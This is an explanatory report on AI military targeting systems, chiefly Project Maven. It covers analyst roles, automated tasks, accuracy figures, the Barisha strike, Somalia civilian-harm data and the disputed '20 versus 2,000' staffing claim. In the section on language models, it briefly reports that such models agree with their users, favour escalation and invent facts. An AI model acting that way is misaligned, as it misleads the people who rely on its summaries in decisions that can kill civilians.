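# AI targeting systems and the military analysts they replace

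## What do intelligence analysts do between an order and a strike?

An AI targeting system is software that helps an armed force find, sort or propose things and people to attack. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme started in 2017 to apply AI to intelligence work and targeting. Journalists have reported that the Israeli army used two others in Gaza: Gospel, which proposes buildings to attack, and Lavender, which scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. In each case a person still formally decides, so such software is usually called a decision-support system.

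Armed forces used to give much of this work to analysts, who turn raw intelligence (video, satellite images, intercepted calls, written reports) into statements about what or who is there. People disagree about how many analysts the software replaces. They also disagree about what is lost with them, because some analysts could stop a strike, or at least slow it down, by saying that something looked wrong.

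The older process is public in outline. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual for all the US services, divides the work into six phases. A commander sets objectives; staff develop and rank possible targets; planners work out which weapons or other means would serve; the commander decides and planners assign forces; units plan and fly the mission; analysts assess the result. The phases overlap and together make up the targeting cycle. The quick version that crews use during operations is called the "kill chain". The manual describes how staff should work, but commanders may depart from it when they judge that circumstances are exceptional.

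### One warehouse

Suppose a commander has ordered forces to cut the enemy's supply of rockets, and a drone films lorries backing up to a warehouse at night.

The collector is the sensor operator, who steers the camera and usually sits beside the pilot at a ground station that may be in Nevada. RAND, a research organisation that studied the Air Force's video work in 2012, described how the operator points the camera where the "customer", normally the commander of a ground unit, wants it. The operator can't veto an attack but has to keep the camera on the building, because a warehouse that nobody films by day may seem to hold fewer civilians than it does.

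The video goes to an imagery analyst at another base, who watches it and reports to the drone's crew and the ground unit. If the analyst sees long crates, the choice between writing "possible rocket crates" and "long crates, contents unknown" affects what happens next. The analyst has no formal power to forbid anything, but people later in the process work from that description, and many of them will never watch the hours of footage behind it.

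A target developer (the services say "targeteer") then opens an electronic target folder on the warehouse for intelligence, planning and legal information. The developer has to establish what the warehouse does for the enemy, how much its loss would hurt and how soon the enemy could replace it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's separate standards for the job include a sample checklist. The warehouse stays off the list of candidate targets until its folder holds a minimum set of data and meets the command's quality standards, so a developer who cannot establish its function can delay its listing.

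The proposal may then go to vetting, in which intelligence agencies check whether the information behind it is accurate and current. The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* makes vetting an ordinary step on the way to the target list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose manual takes precedence, make it optional. They intend it for targets that carry a high risk of mischaracterisation or that may serve civilians as well as the enemy, which could well include a warehouse. They advise against vetting everything, because that would spread the agencies too thin to study the risky cases properly. They also say that the agencies' answers do not limit a commander's authority to strike, and that their purpose is to clarify uncertainty, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike".

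A board or similar body then validates the target by checking whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may fire). Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and religious sites. If the warehouse turned out to contain a school, it would belong on that list.

The weapons planner, or "weaponeer", works out which bomb, fuse and angle of attack would have the intended effect, while trained and certified staff estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby. If there are flats across the road from the target, the planner can propose a smaller bomb. The planner cannot remove a target from the list, but if the expected harm exceeds criteria for the region, the decision passes from the local commander to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Joint Chiefs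 of Staff add that the decision should not rest on a casualty figure alone.

A military lawyer advises the commander and staff throughout. The manual gives the lawyer only an advisory role, and the commander decides whether to accept, reject or change the proposed list of targets. By now the warehouse is one line on a ranked list, and the commander normally hears a summary of the plan.

The unit that flies the mission handles the last step. Its planners and intelligence specialists should check the coordinates, the fuse settings and the likely civilian harm, and raise any errors they find. For a planned target, the U.S. Air Force normally lets whoever operates the weapon decide whether to engage, within that day's orders. Unlike a cruise missile, an aircraft has a pilot who can hold the bomb after seeing children in the yard.

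### Planned and unplanned targets

The warehouse in this version is a deliberate target, meaning that staff study and list it in advance. Air planners normally work 72 to 96 hours ahead of the day's flights, but the target list they draw on can be far older. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, maintains a list compiled over decades, and that thousands of people gather the intelligence and study the satellite photographs behind such lists. Military lawyers scrutinise the entries. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers look at each target again, and if they notice an anomaly they commonly ask for a computer comparison of older and newer images. His sources, former officials and unnamed people familiar with the campaign, described these normal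 checks while explaining how they had failed before a strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab.

Now suppose nobody had listed the warehouse, and at noon the drone films a lorry with a rocket launcher driving into it. The warehouse becomes a dynamic target, one that forces find during operations and strike soon afterwards. Staff in the air operations centre may have only minutes to work through six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Fixing the warehouse means confirming what it is and exactly where it is, and tracking it means keeping sensors on it. The "target" step covers choosing a weapon, estimating civilian harm, checking the no-strike list and getting approval. Staff also sort their finds into those that need a strike at once, those that can wait for the deliberate process, and those that are not targets, which they drop or add to the no-strike list. If they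 cannot tell, they are supposed to keep looking.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general diligence with deliberate and dynamic targets, but accept that staff may know less about a dynamic target before striking it. The U.S. Air Force advises commanders to run the steps at the same time where they can. An armed drone shortens the process further, since the crew that finds the target may be able to fire on it without a lengthy approval. Outside agencies would probably have little time to vet such a target. The Air Force also warns that staff caught up in the daily rhythm can slide into "blind target servicing", hitting whatever comes up with little thought for the purpose. People outside the services can't learn much more detail than this, because ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), the working manual for the army, navy, air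 force and marines, has restricted distribution.

Deliberate and dynamic targeting can overlap. Planners may prepare an attack on a building, watch it, and treat it as a target only when a particular person or piece of equipment arrives. But the typical mistakes differ. More people review a deliberate target, but the information can become outdated before the strike, for example if a warehouse has been turned into a clinic. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore want intelligence agencies to have another chance to raise concerns when much time has passed since validation. Images of a dynamic target are more recent, but fewer people check what they show.

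### Why the work took so many people

RAND listed up to 192 airmen behind a single Predator or Reaper "orbit", which keeps one aircraft or another over an area day and night.

| Group | Jobs | People |
|---|---|---|
| Flying the mission | 10 pilots, 10 sensor operators, 5 mission coordinators, 8 maintenance, 2 leadership, 14 administrative | 49 |
| Take-off and landing near the war zone | 3 pilots, 3 sensor operators, 53 maintenance | 59 |
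| Turning what the drone collects into intelligence | 30 video analysts, 23 signals analysts, 14 maintenance, 17 other support | 84 |

These are maximums that allow for shifts, leave and illness, and crews at the same site can share some people. Of the 192 people, 75 did maintenance and 53 analyzed video or signals. So even software that analyzed every second of video perfectly would affect the work of only a minority of the people supporting the aircraft, though it would affect most of those who could provide information about the warehouse.

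The 30 video analysts were meant to keep a crew of seven on shift. In practice the larger sites typically ran with three or four: someone to watch the screen, someone to talk to the pilot and the ground unit, and a supervisor. Security firms have one guard watch many screens, and RAND asked whether the Air Force could do the same. Its researchers looked at British experiments from the early 1970s, in which people watched staged film of a prison and pressed a button when they saw something suspicious. With one screen they caught every incident. With four or nine they caught 83 to 84 per cent and raised more false alarms, and with sixteen they caught 64 per cent or fewer. Their attention also declined in the second hour. Prison film is only roughly comparable to aerial video of a warehouse, but the drop was large, and RAND's researchers concluded that video that needed watching live should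 have one person per screen.

In 2010 Lieutenant General David Deptula, then the Air Force's intelligence chief, predicted that the service would find itself "swimming in sensors and drowning in data" (quoted in Air Force Magazine's *Will the Air Force Drown in Data?*, 2012). The number of orbits was due to rise to 65, but the bigger change was in the cameras. The old camera supplied one view, while each new wide-area sensor could supply ten or more, and later perhaps 65. RAND estimated that the total could grow from fewer than 60 views to nearly 4,000 by 2015. At 30 analysts per view, that would require 117,000 people, a third of the active-duty Air Force. RAND itself called this a fictitious "scare number". The smaller crews that sites really used would have halved it, and nobody proposed to hire even that many. RAND used the estimate to argue for changing the work. It suggested organising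 analysts by area instead of by aircraft, and looked forward to software that would pick out the video worth a person's time, though it judged such software not yet ready. A year later Cordova, Millard and colleagues (2013), in *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)*, also at RAND, recommended using such systems to steer analysts to the significant frames.

Analysts did more than handle video. The U.S. Air Force acknowledges that air operations centres and similar headquarters typically have too few people to plan targets thoroughly, so they draw on staff far from the fighting. The general who commanded American air forces in the 2011 campaign over Libya said that one such remote centre developed about three-quarters of the targets, 90 per cent of the weapons solutions and three-quarters of the estimates of civilian harm.

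Analysts also had to gather data from separate systems that could not exchange it, sometimes carrying printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in March 2026 that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. He was speaking from memory, cited no measurement and had an interest in defending the programme, but his account fits the other descriptions.

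*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, includes Cukor's remark and describes the backlog that preceded Maven. Over Iraq and Afghanistan, there were consistently more cameras recording than trained analysts to watch, and some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. How much went unwatched is not public. To indicate the scale, the explainer cites an estimate that the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, gave CSIS in 2022: one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of imagery from Maxar's satellites. At that pace, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts (85 times 365). The estimate comes from a vendor, covers satellites rather than drones, and assumes that somebody would want to look at all the imagery. Still, when the Pentagon set up Project Maven in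 2017, it had footage that nobody was reviewing, as well as analysts it might replace.

### Who counts as a check

Most of the people in this chain did necessary work, but many had no say in whether a bomb fell. A person is a check, rather than merely present, if their objection or refusal would in practice stop, delay or expose a strike. Rank and job title are poor guides to who is a check. The imagery analyst has no formal authority over the warehouse, but is a check if the strike team habitually waits when the analyst types "children by the loading bay". A lawyer who is entitled to advise but is consulted only after the bomb has fallen is not a check.

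It is harder to judge how much vetting staff can restrain a strike. They cannot stop the warehouse strike, and a commander may read their doubts and go ahead. But waiting for their answer takes time, and investigators may later find a written doubt on file. Whether that restrains anyone depends on whether commanders expect an investigation. The mechanics' influence is easier to judge. Drones cannot fly without them, but they know nothing about the warehouse, and a squadron can usually replace a mechanic who objects.

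People who agree on the staffing figures still disagree about the effect of automating this work. If Cukor is about right, most of what analysts did was clerical, and software that takes over the fetching could leave their judgment intact or give them more time to use it. Others worry that the clerical work and the judgment were mixed, since someone who has to carry reports between terminals may notice that two of them disagree. Either could be true of a given job, and the head count doesn't show which. Software now does some of the watching and sorting, and some of the matching of weapons to targets, so it matters which of these people it removes and whether they acted as checks.

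## How does Project Maven find targets, and which analyst tasks does it take over?

Project Maven began as a way to process drone video that nobody had time to watch. In April 2017 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, signed a memo creating a small Pentagon team, the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, and put Drew Cukor in charge. According to Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), which draws on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors who worked on the project, Cukor also wanted AI to bring the people who find targets closer to the people who fire at them. Much of what the system does now follows from that aim.

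The name "Maven" refers to both a programme and a platform. The programme produces computer-vision models that pick out objects in images. The platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System, is where staff view the models' output alongside other intelligence and pass targets along. Press reports use "Maven" for either, so readers can mistake a figure for how often a model recognises a tank for a measure of the whole system.

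### From one team to the whole Marine Corps

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the programme in 2026, says the military first used Maven's models in the field in December 2017, in Iraq and Syria and at an airbase in Somalia. Her account is cited in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars. An earlier Airwars article, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), puts the first major deployment in 2022, when Ukrainian forces received a basic version to help them spot Russian vehicles, people and buildings. Both dates can be right if the early deployments were small. The number of strikes the early deployments contributed to is still classified.

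Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after protests by its staff, and Palantir took its place. The platform then developed through Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Soldiers tested the software and developers revised it in 90-day cycles, with at least 21 companies taking part. In the first exercise, in late 2020, soldiers and Marines used commercial satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Republic World's *US Army's Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System* reports that passing the target to a Marine missile system took more than 12 hours, and that later exercises cut this to under a minute. Those times measure how fast data moved between units and exclude any time people spent checking the target.

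General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps and championed the project, later brought Maven into Central Command. In 2022 the Pentagon split the programme between two offices. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles imagery and maps, took the computer-vision models, while the Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the platform's licences and ran its text functions. Federal News Network's *Scarlet Dragon exercises, Maven Smart System paving the way for AI adoption* (2024) describes a June 2024 contract, worth up to $480 million, that took the platform to thousands of users. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*.

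On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote to Pentagon officials that the Maven Smart System would become a programme of record. That gives it a formal place in the budget, which makes it harder to drop. Feinberg also moved oversight of the whole platform to the Chief Digital and AI Office. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for the platform and a second system, the Joint Fires Network, combined. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* reported that by September the head of that office was describing uses in logistics, force readiness and budgeting. Since 1 October a new licence has opened the platform to all Marine Corps commands. Previously only some units had access, and only on one secret network. Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) reports about 5,500 Marine users in the month before an August summit.

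The total number of users is less certain. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 in spring 2026, based on a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Many of these users do not work on targeting. For example, a Marine who files a situation report through a Maven application counts as a user.

### One target, step by step

Suppose the lorries back up to the warehouse again, but this time the headquarters uses the Maven Smart System. Public descriptions of the system come mainly from Pentagon demonstrations, Palantir's documentation and Probasco's research. They agree on the order of events but describe how the system should work when everything goes well.

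The process starts with data feeds. Manson reported that Central Command drew on 179 separate feeds in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown a lot since. The feeds include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals, intelligence databases and public material such as social media posts. For the warehouse, the system might hold tonight's video, a satellite photograph from last month and a file written three years ago. The system can also limit what each user sees by role and security clearance, which lets allied officers work on the same platform.

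The next step is computer vision. To build a model, people draw boxes around objects in thousands of images and label them "tank", "lorry" or "person". The developers then adjust the model until its boxes match the human ones, and run it on new images. According to the Wikipedia article *Project Maven*, the training set contains at least 4 million labelled images. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, estimates that a single algorithm needs perhaps 10,000. These models normally give each box a score, and someone sets the cut-off below which boxes are hidden. A lower cut-off shows more of the real tanks, but also more tractors mistaken for tanks. Analysts who do not know the cut-off cannot judge how likely it is that an empty screen means there are no tanks.

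On the Maven screen, a yellow box marks a possible target and a blue box marks friendly forces or a no-strike zone. Each lorry at the warehouse gets a yellow box because the model has matched the shape of a lorry. The model has no information about rockets, who is driving or why the lorries came unless another feed supplies it.

An analyst then confirms or rejects the label. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the opening of a Bloomberg article about an early trial in 2020. A program scanned satellite pictures and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers looked at the same pictures and agreed, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. CSIS calls this validation quick and straightforward. But Manson told GZERO Media (2026) about an army artillery targeter who started out sceptical, was won over, and then found himself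 clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each item. Though this is one man's experience at second hand, it shows how the job changes. An analyst who reviews boxes looks mainly at what the model has boxed, and so may miss a school bus in the next street that someone watching the warehouse for an hour could notice.

The confirmed lorries go on a map with everything else, and the analyst can click from the video to the radar track to the old file on one screen. This replaces the printouts and the walking between terminals. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to move detections by hand through "about eight or nine systems". Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that by September he was saying Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" of these old computer systems.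 He gave no number for the people who ran them.

If the analyst thinks the warehouse is worth attacking, they nominate it as a target. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, staff identify and locate possible targets, filter out the unlawful ones, rank the rest by priority and assign them to firing units. The software routes nominations between staff and up the chain of command. Public accounts do not describe it filtering out unlawful targets by itself. It can display places on the no-strike list, but this helps reviewers only if the list is accurate.

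The system also proposes what to strike with by ranking the aircraft and launchers in the area. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. According to CSIS, the same interface shows information about civilians in the region. Comparing launchers this way is a much smaller job than the weaponeer's work on bombs and fuses.

A commander, or someone with delegated authority, approves the strike, and the system can send that decision directly to the weapon. Afterwards, staff watch the result through the same feeds, and the platform stores their damage assessments. Analysts still examine the images and judge what the bomb hit.

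### What language models add

Maven uses a computer-vision model for images and a large language model, the type of software behind chatbots, for text. Officials told Military Times that it processes about 6 million pages a day. Anthropic's model Claude has done the text work so far, but a dispute with the Pentagon has put its future there in doubt.

Sean Batir, Maven's chief technology officer at the NGA until 2025, described the model's uses to Manson. Analysts can ask it questions in ordinary language, such as "which warehouses in this district had lorries outside after midnight?", instead of searching each feed. It can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision software, for instance that the same lorries visit three buildings every Thursday. It can also help analysts interpret what an enemy intends, and draft possible courses of action for a commander to choose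 between.

Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, lists several tools built on this. Maven Threads lets staff ask questions about documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants loaded with a unit's own information, and Maven Logic lets people who can't program build small functions. Another feature handles the slow, dull paperwork of sharing intelligence with allies. It tracks disclosure rules and requests, then sends out whatever the rules allow.

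How staff use these tools in a real operation is less clear. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asks an assistant about enemy forces and receives proposed plans, but the scenario was invented and the company still had to build the functions shown. A Palantir blog post in March 2026 described an AI agent receiving detections from drone sensors and producing recommendations. Both accounts come from the vendor. An unnamed NGA official told Manson that language models multiply targeting speed by five, on top of the gain from computer vision, but that figure doesn't measure whether the answers are right.

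The language layer also takes over more of analysts' work than the yellow boxes do. When a model boxes a tractor as a tank, the analyst can see the mistake in the picture, but when it condenses ten reports on the warehouse into a paragraph and leaves out the one that says "contents unknown", the analyst has to open the reports to find out. Manson told GZERO Media that the US military knows these models tend to agree with their users, favour escalation, show bias and invent facts, and that it lacks sufficient fixes for any of these faults.

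### Which tasks move and which stay

The table sorts the jobs at the warehouse by how much of each the software does, as far as public descriptions go.

| Task | Status | What the software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data from separate systems | Mostly automated | Brings connected feeds onto one map | Find what is missing or out of date |
| Counting vehicles or people in an image | Mostly automated | Counts the objects it detects | Check counts that matter |
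| First look through video and satellite images | Mostly automated | Boxes possible targets | Look at what the model left unboxed, if they have time |
| Saying what an object is | Assisted | Proposes a label | Confirm or reject it |
| Finding patterns across reports and detections | Assisted | Summarises and answers questions | Decide whether the pattern means anything |
| Drafting courses of action | Assisted | Produces options | Choose, change or discard them |
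| Picking an aircraft or launcher | Assisted | Ranks those within reach | Make the choice |
| Sending an approved target to the firing unit | Mostly automated | Transmits the decision | Approve it first |
| Assessing damage | Assisted | Shows the feeds and stores the assessment | Judge the result |
| Establishing what a building is for | Mostly human | Finds and displays relevant files | Weigh the evidence |
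| Vetting, legal advice, approval | Human | Carries the request and the reply | Object, advise, decide |

Project Maven most changes the work of video analysts and of staff who spent their days fetching data. Target developers, lawyers and vetting staff keep their formal jobs, but they now receive cases as fast as the software produces them. Calling a task "mostly human" also guarantees less than it seems to, because a language model that summarises the file on a building does part of the work of establishing what the building is for, even if an analyst signs the result.

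Armed forces usually present this automation as help for analysts. In DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield* (2026), the Army's V Corps describes Maven as a "digital spotter" that lets people get through thousands of hours of video. On that account, the same analysts cover more footage. A headquarters could instead use the same software to cover the same footage with fewer analysts. Which of these happens depends on staffing decisions and on how good the detections are when no person is also watching the footage.

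### How often the detections are right

The most quoted accuracy figures come from Bloomberg's February 2024 article. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven. Maven's figure could drop to 30 per cent on a snowy day. Later summaries often replace "tank" with "objects", which makes the comparison sound broader than it was.

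A detector can miss a real tank or box something else, so one percentage cannot fully describe its performance. Suppose, for simplicity, that 60 per cent means the model finds 60 of every 100 tanks. An analyst who reviews its boxes can throw out the tractors but will never see the other 40 tanks. If analysts who watch every image find 84 tanks, replacing them with people who only check boxes would miss more tanks. But if the analysts have time for only a tenth of the images, they find about 8 tanks in 100, far fewer than the model's 60. These figures therefore support using Maven on footage that nobody would otherwise open, but count against using it to replace people who were already watching.

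The 2024 comparison does not give a false alarm rate, which matters more for civilians than the rate of missed tanks.

Other evidence suggests that the models become less accurate when the surroundings change. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Manson's book describes models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan but 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people stood in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty ground. Models also struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. By her account, the earliest models fell below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes below 10. Airwars wrote in March 2026 that accuracy can drop below 30 per cent in desert such as western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. It cited no test or date, so the figure may be older.

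Developers can fix some of this. Soldiers told Probasco that they noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted and worked with the developers to improve it across different conditions. They could notice the decline because they could still read the images well themselves, and a unit that had lost that skill might have kept accepting the algorithm's results.

Nobody appears to have published a newer comparison between Maven and human analysts. CSIS writes that the system has improved dramatically since 2024 and speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The improvement is plausible, given how fast computer vision has advanced and how much money the programme has received. On rigor and judgment, the explainer includes figures for speed and staffing but no error rates.

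### The Barisha strike

Even when Maven detects a vehicle correctly, the detection can change who is attacked. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), The Intercept's version of Shabibi's Airwars investigation, describes a strike 300 metres away. A man named Barakat was riding home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press. Most of the American surveillance was pointed at the compound, but Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's right arm.

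The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, it opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

If her account is right, the model found the vehicle, as its makers intended. People had to judge whether the men inside were a threat, with very little time and without having watched the vehicle before. Without the software, they might have missed the vehicle and Barakat might have got home, or they might have spotted it a minute later and fired anyway. We can't tell which from one case, but the case does show that software can add candidates for attack faster than it adds knowledge about them.

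### The Somalia figures

Shabibi's investigation also tries to measure Maven's effect across many strikes by comparing the two years before its models arrived in Somalia, in December 2017, with the two years after. Airwars has counted alleged US attacks there since 2007. According to The Intercept (2020), its database combines statements by US Africa Command with local and international news, photographs, videos, social media posts and military documents that journalists obtained through freedom of information requests. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results.

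| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The finding that deaths more than tripled mostly reflects an increase in the number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19.

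The rise from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 is the more interesting result because it suggests that individual strikes became more dangerous for civilians. But the fractions represent only about 9 of 64 strikes and just over 30 of 153, and a gap of that size would appear by chance more than one time in ten even if the risk had stayed the same. The counts also depend on what local people could report, which may have changed over four years.

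Strike policy also changed. The Intercept (2019) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which lifted Obama-era restrictions requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could raise the number of strikes and the toll of each one, with or without AI.

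The rules loosened nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes about fifteen months under strict rules and nine under loose ones. Comparing only those nine months with the period after Maven arrived would be a fairer test of the software, though the other changes would still make its effect hard to isolate.

Over the longer term, the number of strikes in Somalia also seems to follow the president's policy more closely than the software. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* cites counts by the think tank New America of 48 strikes in Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first term and 51 in Biden's four years. At least 190 more followed in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. Strikes fell by about three-quarters under Biden while Maven was spreading through the armed forces, though it is not public whether crews in Somalia were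 still using it then.

The investigation acknowledges much of this. It calls the rise consistent with Maven's goals of finding more targets and striking them sooner, and says that other factors contributed. It concludes more firmly that there is no evidence that AI made strikes more accurate or reduced harm. That is a fair reply to official claims. A Palantir spokesperson called the technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", and The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* quotes a defence official who said that Maven offers a "better layer of protection". The Somalia data do not support these claims, though they also cannot show that the software made things worse.

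To separate the two, researchers would need to know which strikes began with a Maven detection and compare them with similar strikes under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes began that way, and may not always know. In February 2024 the US struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find them. The military later acknowledged that it had unintentionally killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, in Iraq that night. When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first said that nothing indicated its use at any point, and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm, and none examined the technology used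 to choose the target.

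## Did 20 people really do the work of 2,000?

Most public claims about how many analysts Maven replaces come from one comparison. In Army exercises, about 20 people using the Maven Smart System supposedly matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the comparison were fair, the software would make 99 of every 100 people in the older process unnecessary, including many who might have noticed a mistake.

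### Where the figure comes from

Probasco published the comparison in August 2024 in her study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. She wrote that the 18th Airborne Corps had shown it could "match the performance" of the 2003 time-critical targeting cell, which handled targets that had to be struck at short notice. Many people regard that cell as the most efficient in US military history. The corps's cell had roughly 20 people, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

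The corps did this in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which start with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco did not publish the measurement or give a reference for it. "Performance" could mean the number of targets, the minutes between finding a target and firing at it, or the share of targets people identified correctly. She had reason to leave out detail, since the system was in operational use and her subject was how the Army got it built. She did not name the people she interviewed, and her team watched one exercise in June 2023.

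Two years later, *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) dated the achievement to 2022 and credited the analysis to CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. So someone probably did measure something, but the paper's only reference for the analysis is the 2024 study. CSIS links the same result to the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

The claim became stronger as people repeated it. Army Times reported in 2024 that 20 soldiers had managed the "same workload". In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the NGA, told a conference that the team had used Maven to "match and even exceed" the 2003 cell, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). Whitworth's agency made Maven's computer-vision models, so he may have seen classified results, but he was also promoting his own programme.

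Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* quotes a stronger claim from Chad Wahlquist, an architect of the system at Palantir, who said he had seen "stats" in which 2,000 intelligence officers did the work, and "Now that's 20". He works for the vendor and was repeating figures he had seen elsewhere. Probasco had written "staff members", a broader group, since most of the staff who run an air war are not intelligence officers.

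### What the 2,000 probably counted

*Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, a U.S. Air Force public affairs story that Orban wrote during the war, describes the 2003 cell as a 25-person team. The cell sat inside the Combined Air Operations Center, the headquarters in Saudi Arabia that ran the air campaign. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a tally that the air commander's staff compiled at the end of April, lists 672 people in the whole centre before the war and 1,966 on 21 March 2003, in the war's first days.

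The figure of 2,000 therefore looks like a count of the whole centre. Nobody has confirmed this, and 1,966 is slightly less than "more than two thousand", though staff in the United States also supported the centre. Wahlquist's version is harder to reconcile with the records. The Air Force deployed 1,356 intelligence personnel across all its bases for the entire war, so the other services and allies would have had to contribute a very large share of any 2,000 intelligence officers working on one cell's targets.

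If the inference is right, the 20-to-2,000 ratio compares a cell in 2022 with a headquarters in 2003. Comparing the two cells gives 20 people in 2022 against 25 in 2003. Comparing the two headquarters would require knowing how many people supported the corps's cell, which Probasco does not report.

Neither 25 nor 1,966 is quite a fair count of the people behind the 2003 cell's work. Most of the 1,966 had little to do with urgent targets. Coalition aircraft flew 41,404 sorties in 30 days, and someone had to schedule the tankers, keep aircraft out of each other's way and plan the cargo flights and leaflet drops. But 25 people could not have done the job alone. Orban wrote that the cell worked with other planners in the centre before any attack got approval. *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003) described staff who estimated the risk to civilians around the clock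 and sent the most dangerous cases up the chain of command. The true number lies somewhere between the two counts and could be in the hundreds.

The cell's output was also smaller than its reputation suggests. Over 720 hours, the coalition flew 156 missions against time-sensitive targets, which then meant leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, and another 686 against other dynamic targets. That is slightly more than one mission an hour, which a team of 20 could plausibly match with or without AI. If Probasco meant that the corps matched the cell's speed, the result is more impressive, but speed per staff member isn't a very useful measure.

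The jobs also differed, since the 2003 cell directed aircraft already in flight and the corps mainly directs artillery and missiles. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves call planning air attacks "significantly more complex" than Army targeting, because planners must coordinate aircraft, crews and refuelling. They use this to argue for bringing AI into air planning, but it also weakens the comparison.

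Not all of the improvement since 2003 comes from AI. The 2003 cell already had satellite photographs, maps, and lists of aircraft and weapons on its computers. Army artillery staff, by contrast, had no easy access to satellite images before the Maven Smart System, according to Probasco. The corps benefited partly from getting those images, on a network that sent requests and approvals to the right person.

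### Who the 20 leaves out

Even an accurate count of the corps's cell would miss most of the people who made its work possible.

| Group | What they contribute |
|---|---|
| Sensor operators and satellite staff | Collect the images |
| Data labellers | Draw the boxes from which the models learn |
| Model builders and testers | Train the models, and check and repair them every 90 days |
| Field engineers from the companies | Sit with the soldiers, teach them the system and collect complaints |
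| Target developers and vetting staff elsewhere | Build and check lists before an operation |
| Firing units and aircrew | Carry out the strike |

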